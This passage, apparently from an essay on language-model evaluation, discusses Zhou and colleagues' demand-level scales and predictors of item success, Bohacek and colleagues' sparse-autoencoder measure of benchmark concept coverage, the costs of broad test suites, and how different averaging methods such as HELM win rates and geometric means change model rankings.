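As a multiple-choice item with four options, the umbrella question is at level 2 for verbal comprehension, and a random guess is right one time in four. The rubric for verbal expression puts multiple-choice questions at level 1, however long the options are, because the model only has to pick one. This example assumes that the item is also at level 1 for everyday knowledge, critical thinking and understanding other people's minds, and at level 0 on the other 13 scales.

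Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula for combining these demands with a model's abilities. For each scale, it turns the difference between ability a and demand d into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

When ability equals demand, the result is 0.5. For a model with an ability of 4 on every scale, it is 0.88 for comprehension, 0.95 for each of the four demands at level 1 and 0.98 for each of the other 13. The formula then combines these 18 numbers and the chance of guessing, u, in a kind of average:

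S = [(σ₁^r + σ₂^r + … + σ₁₈^r + u^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The setting r = 0.25 separated successes from failures best. With it, the model's predicted chance of answering the umbrella question is 0.91.

Suppose that its comprehension ability is only 1 and the rest are unchanged. Its value for comprehension falls from 0.88 to 0.27, but the overall prediction falls only to 0.86. A reader who can't follow the story should do much worse. Because the formula combines comprehension with 18 other numbers, one serious weakness barely lowers the prediction. The formula is therefore better at ranking items by difficulty than at estimating the chance of success. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues use a statistical model trained on each language model's past successes and failures, which can learn that one shortfall is enough to cause failure.

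The umbrella question also shows a problem with the levels. Zhou and colleagues want a given level to mean the same on every scale, and as a rule of thumb they expect about one person in 10^(level − 1) to solve an item. At level 2 that is one person in ten, yet nearly every adult who can read could explain the umbrella. They leave proper calibration to future work. Until someone does it, a 4 in comprehension and a 4 in chemistry may not be equally difficult, and there is little basis for claiming that one item is twice as demanding as another.

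### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Zhou and colleagues used the levels for every item to compare the abilities each benchmark is claimed to measure with those its items require. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if the average demand for it was at least 2 and the standard deviation was at least 1, so that the items covered a range of difficulty. They counted it as specific if the average demand for every unrelated ability was below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for everything it was claimed to measure.

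The most relevant case is a set of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The set is meant to measure reading comprehension and two kinds of reasoning, but by these criteria it was sensitive to none of them. Only its demands for everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences were high and varied enough. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was sensitive to how well a model can search through the information it receives.

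This is a weaker criticism of the LSAT than it sounds. If every question required level 3 comprehension, the standard deviation would be 0 and the test would fail the first condition. It would measure degrees of comprehension poorly, but nobody could pass it without reading well. The second condition is hard for any natural reading test to meet, because understanding real texts requires knowledge of the world. The cut-offs of 2 and 1 are also conventions, and a benchmark just below one of them fails outright.

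The demand levels are more persuasive as an explanation of conflicting results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, 61.8 percent on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3 percent on the hard half, although all three test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item has demand levels of only 2, 1 and 0 for these abilities, while typical items in the hard half of OlymMATH have levels of about 4 and sometimes 5. One could therefore call the model good or bad at mathematical reasoning depending on the test, so it is more useful to report the level at which it starts to fail.

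Zhou and colleagues did not rate SuperGLUE, RACE or DREAM. Their rubrics would suit all three, since the items are short English texts with definite answers. The researchers who created RACE sorted a sample of its questions by the type of reasoning needed, but this doesn't measure difficulty. Ratings would show whether RACE includes any comprehension items above level 3, and how many of its questions are hard because of the knowledge they assume.

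Zhou and colleagues also point out that merging many benchmarks, as BIG-bench did, makes the collection more sensitive because its items cover a wide range of demands. But a single total mixes those demands, so it doesn't show whether a model lost points for weak chemistry or weak reading. Collecting more tasks therefore helps only if researchers keep the results separate.

### Predicting success on new items

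The strongest test of the scales is whether they can predict which new items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on each item's 18 demand levels and unguessability, without the item's text. They judged it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A benchmark average alone also scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same probability.

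The table compares this with other predictors. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for stronger ones.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | Lower than demand levels |
| One rating of overall difficulty by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
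| Only unguessability, length and unusualness | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The demand levels predict success as well as a language model that reads the question, and they predict it better on unfamiliar material. On average, the predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones, typically differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

The third row shows that on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone with a new use in mind, predictions based only on GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty score within 0.05 of those based on all the detailed ratings together. The detailed ratings also suggest why a model will fail, but much of their predictive power comes from general difficulty. The fourth row shows that a good deal of it comes from features unrelated to ability, such as whether an item is multiple choice.

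Verbal comprehension seems to have contributed little to the predictions. Zhou and colleagues list the ten most useful predictors for each of three families of models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and verbal comprehension is on none of the lists. The difficulty of judging whether one knows the answer is near the top of all three. This suggests that a reading score alone would be a poor guide to where these models fail. It doesn't show that reading is easy for them, because the battery contains a lot of mathematics and science, and comprehension may overlap with other demands.

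The models are also old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, was released in December 2024. It and the other reasoning models were the hardest to predict on new benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard items. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so the researchers had to estimate some abilities by extending the curve beyond the data. Measuring the models of late 2026 would require items at levels 6 and 7, which don't exist yet.

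The method also doesn't fill the gaps it finds. One of its scales covers verbal expression, and level 4 of that scale includes writing a detailed legal brief. But Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, because a model can't grade them reliably enough, so few of their items demand much expression. Only about 300 items clearly measure how well models understand other people's minds.

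### Looking for concepts that no test touches

Someone has to choose the scales before items can be rated, so a test maker can't rate an item for an ability that nobody thought of. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first released in December 2025, that takes its list of topics from inside a language model.

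As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break these numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as football or palindromes, and another language model writes a label for each. Bohacek and colleagues call these features concepts. They run every item of a benchmark through the model, average each concept's activation over the words of the item, and calculate

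coverage = total activation of the concept / average total for all concepts

A coverage of 1 means that the benchmark tests the concept as much as the average concept, and a value near 0 means that it hardly tests it. The coverage of a collection is the average across its benchmarks.

They applied this to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, using Llama 3.1 8B and its tens of thousands of concepts. Coverage was very uneven. One of the best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, while 314 concepts, about 1 percent, were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many of the missing concepts were about the assistant's own role, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, and others were about law and regulation. This gap matters because models often failed to ask for missing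 information in the tests of conversation.

Nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30 percent of the concepts. That figure overstates the problem, because a benchmark need not cover concepts irrelevant to what it tests, such as football in a test of arithmetic. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model to judge relevance, and it classed between 5 and 35 percent of Llama's concepts as relevant to any one benchmark. A gap is informative when the missing concept is relevant to the benchmark. For example, AGI Eval, a collection of human exams that includes the LSAT, lacked a concept labelled as the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence. Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, lacked a concept for instructions about how someone should behave.

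The results are fairly stable. Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the items, and the coverage scores barely changed. They also repeated it with concepts from another model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes, though the individual concepts did not match one to one.

Because the method uses a model's own concepts, it can't detect that the tests leave out something the model has no concept for, such as a grammatical feature of Guarani. The main analyses also used small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whose concepts may be coarser than those of leading models. Labels can mislead because they are short guesses about what a feature responds to. The formula measures activation only on an item's input, so a benchmark that requires models to explain their limitations might still seem to lack that concept, because the explanation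 would be in the answer.

A test item can also mention a concept without testing it, as when a passage mentions palindromes but the question is about something else. Bohacek and colleagues therefore weight each item's score by how strongly the item activates the concept. Llama did badly on items about palindromes, time periods and politely refusing a request. But the researchers did not control for difficulty, so a concept may look like a weakness only because it tends to occur in hard questions. The method is a good way to identify possible weaknesses, which someone then has to check with new items.

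### What breadth costs

Larger collections of tests also contain more bad items. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items, almost all from papers at leading conferences in 2024, and ended with 16,108, a loss of 27 percent. They removed 16 percent because GPT-4o gave them the lowest mark for the accuracy of the answer key, for objectivity or for clarity. They later removed 12 percent of the remaining items because two model graders did not confidently agree on whether an answer was right.

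Some of the discarded items were probably fine. A researcher checked 50 items whose answer keys GPT-4o had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with the flag in 32 percent of cases, disagreed in 6 percent and was unsure about the other 62 percent. Checking thousands of specialist questions properly would require specialists in every field.

Broad testing also takes a lot of money, computing and human time. Liang and colleagues spent about $38,000 on fees for commercial models and used 19,500 GPU hours to run HELM on 30 models. For the general scales, a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale. At that rate, the full set of 289,944 ratings would take between 2,900 and 5,800 hours, so the method is practical only with a model as the rater. Careful selection of items can at least reduce the amount of testing. Zhou and colleagues found that a much smaller set, which left out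 items with duplicate demands, gave nearly the same ability profiles.

### Rankings that depend on the average

To rank models, a broad collection of tests also has to combine results from more dissimilar tasks. For example, it might have to rank a model that is excellent at three reading tasks but poor at writing against one that is fairly good at everything.

| | Reading | Inference | Word meaning | Writing |
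|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 35 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Four reasonable ways of combining these scores give different winners:

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80 | 78 | A |
| Geometric mean | 74 | 78 | B |
| Average with writing worth half | 65 | 78 | B |
| Tasks won | 3 | 1 | A |

The plain average favours A partly because the suite has three reading tasks and one writing task. With three writing tasks and one reading task, B would win easily. When a collection grows by contribution, the result still depends on these weights even though nobody chooses them.

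HELM originally ranked models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. If only A and B are compared, A has a win rate of 75 percent and B has 25 percent. Suppose three weaker models are added, each scoring 70 on the first three tasks and 50 on writing. A still beats every other model on the first three tasks and none on writing, so its win rate stays at 75 percent. B now beats three of the four other models on the first three tasks and all four on writing, which raises its win rate to 81 percent. B therefore ranks above A, although neither model's answers have changed. HELM Capabilities uses the average score instead.

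Computer engineers, who test machines by timing them on a set of programs, also argued for decades about how to average the results. John Mashey, who helped found the benchmarking organisation SPEC, tried to settle the dispute in *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004). He argued that each kind of average suits a different purpose, and that people were quarrelling because they hadn't said what theirs was.

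If a buyer knows which programs a machine will run and how often, the buyer should weight the results accordingly. Similarly, a company choosing a language model would give writing half the weight if half of its requests were for writing. If the programs are only a sample and the buyer wants to know how two machines compare in general, Mashey recommends the geometric mean of the speed ratios. Suppose machine X is twice as fast as Y on one program and half as fast on another. The plain average of the ratios is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, so X seems 25 percent faster. But dividing Y's speeds by X's gives the same two numbers, so Y also seems 25 percent faster. The geometric mean is 1 either way, which means the machines tie.

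This argument doesn't carry over directly to percentages of right answers, because one can just as well count the wrong ones. Suppose one model scores 99 and 60 on two tasks and another scores 90 and 70. The second model leads on the geometric mean of right answers (79 to 77), but the first leads on the geometric mean of errors (6 to 17, where lower is better). There is therefore no special reason to treat Shavrina and Malykh's geometric ranking of the SuperGLUE leaderboard as the correct one.

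Mashey also wanted benchmarkers to report how much results vary from program to program, along with the average, and the same advice applies to language tests. Model A averages 80, with a spread of 60 points between its best and worst tasks, while model B scores 78 on every task. Anyone who needs a model that can write would learn more from the spread than from A's two-point lead.
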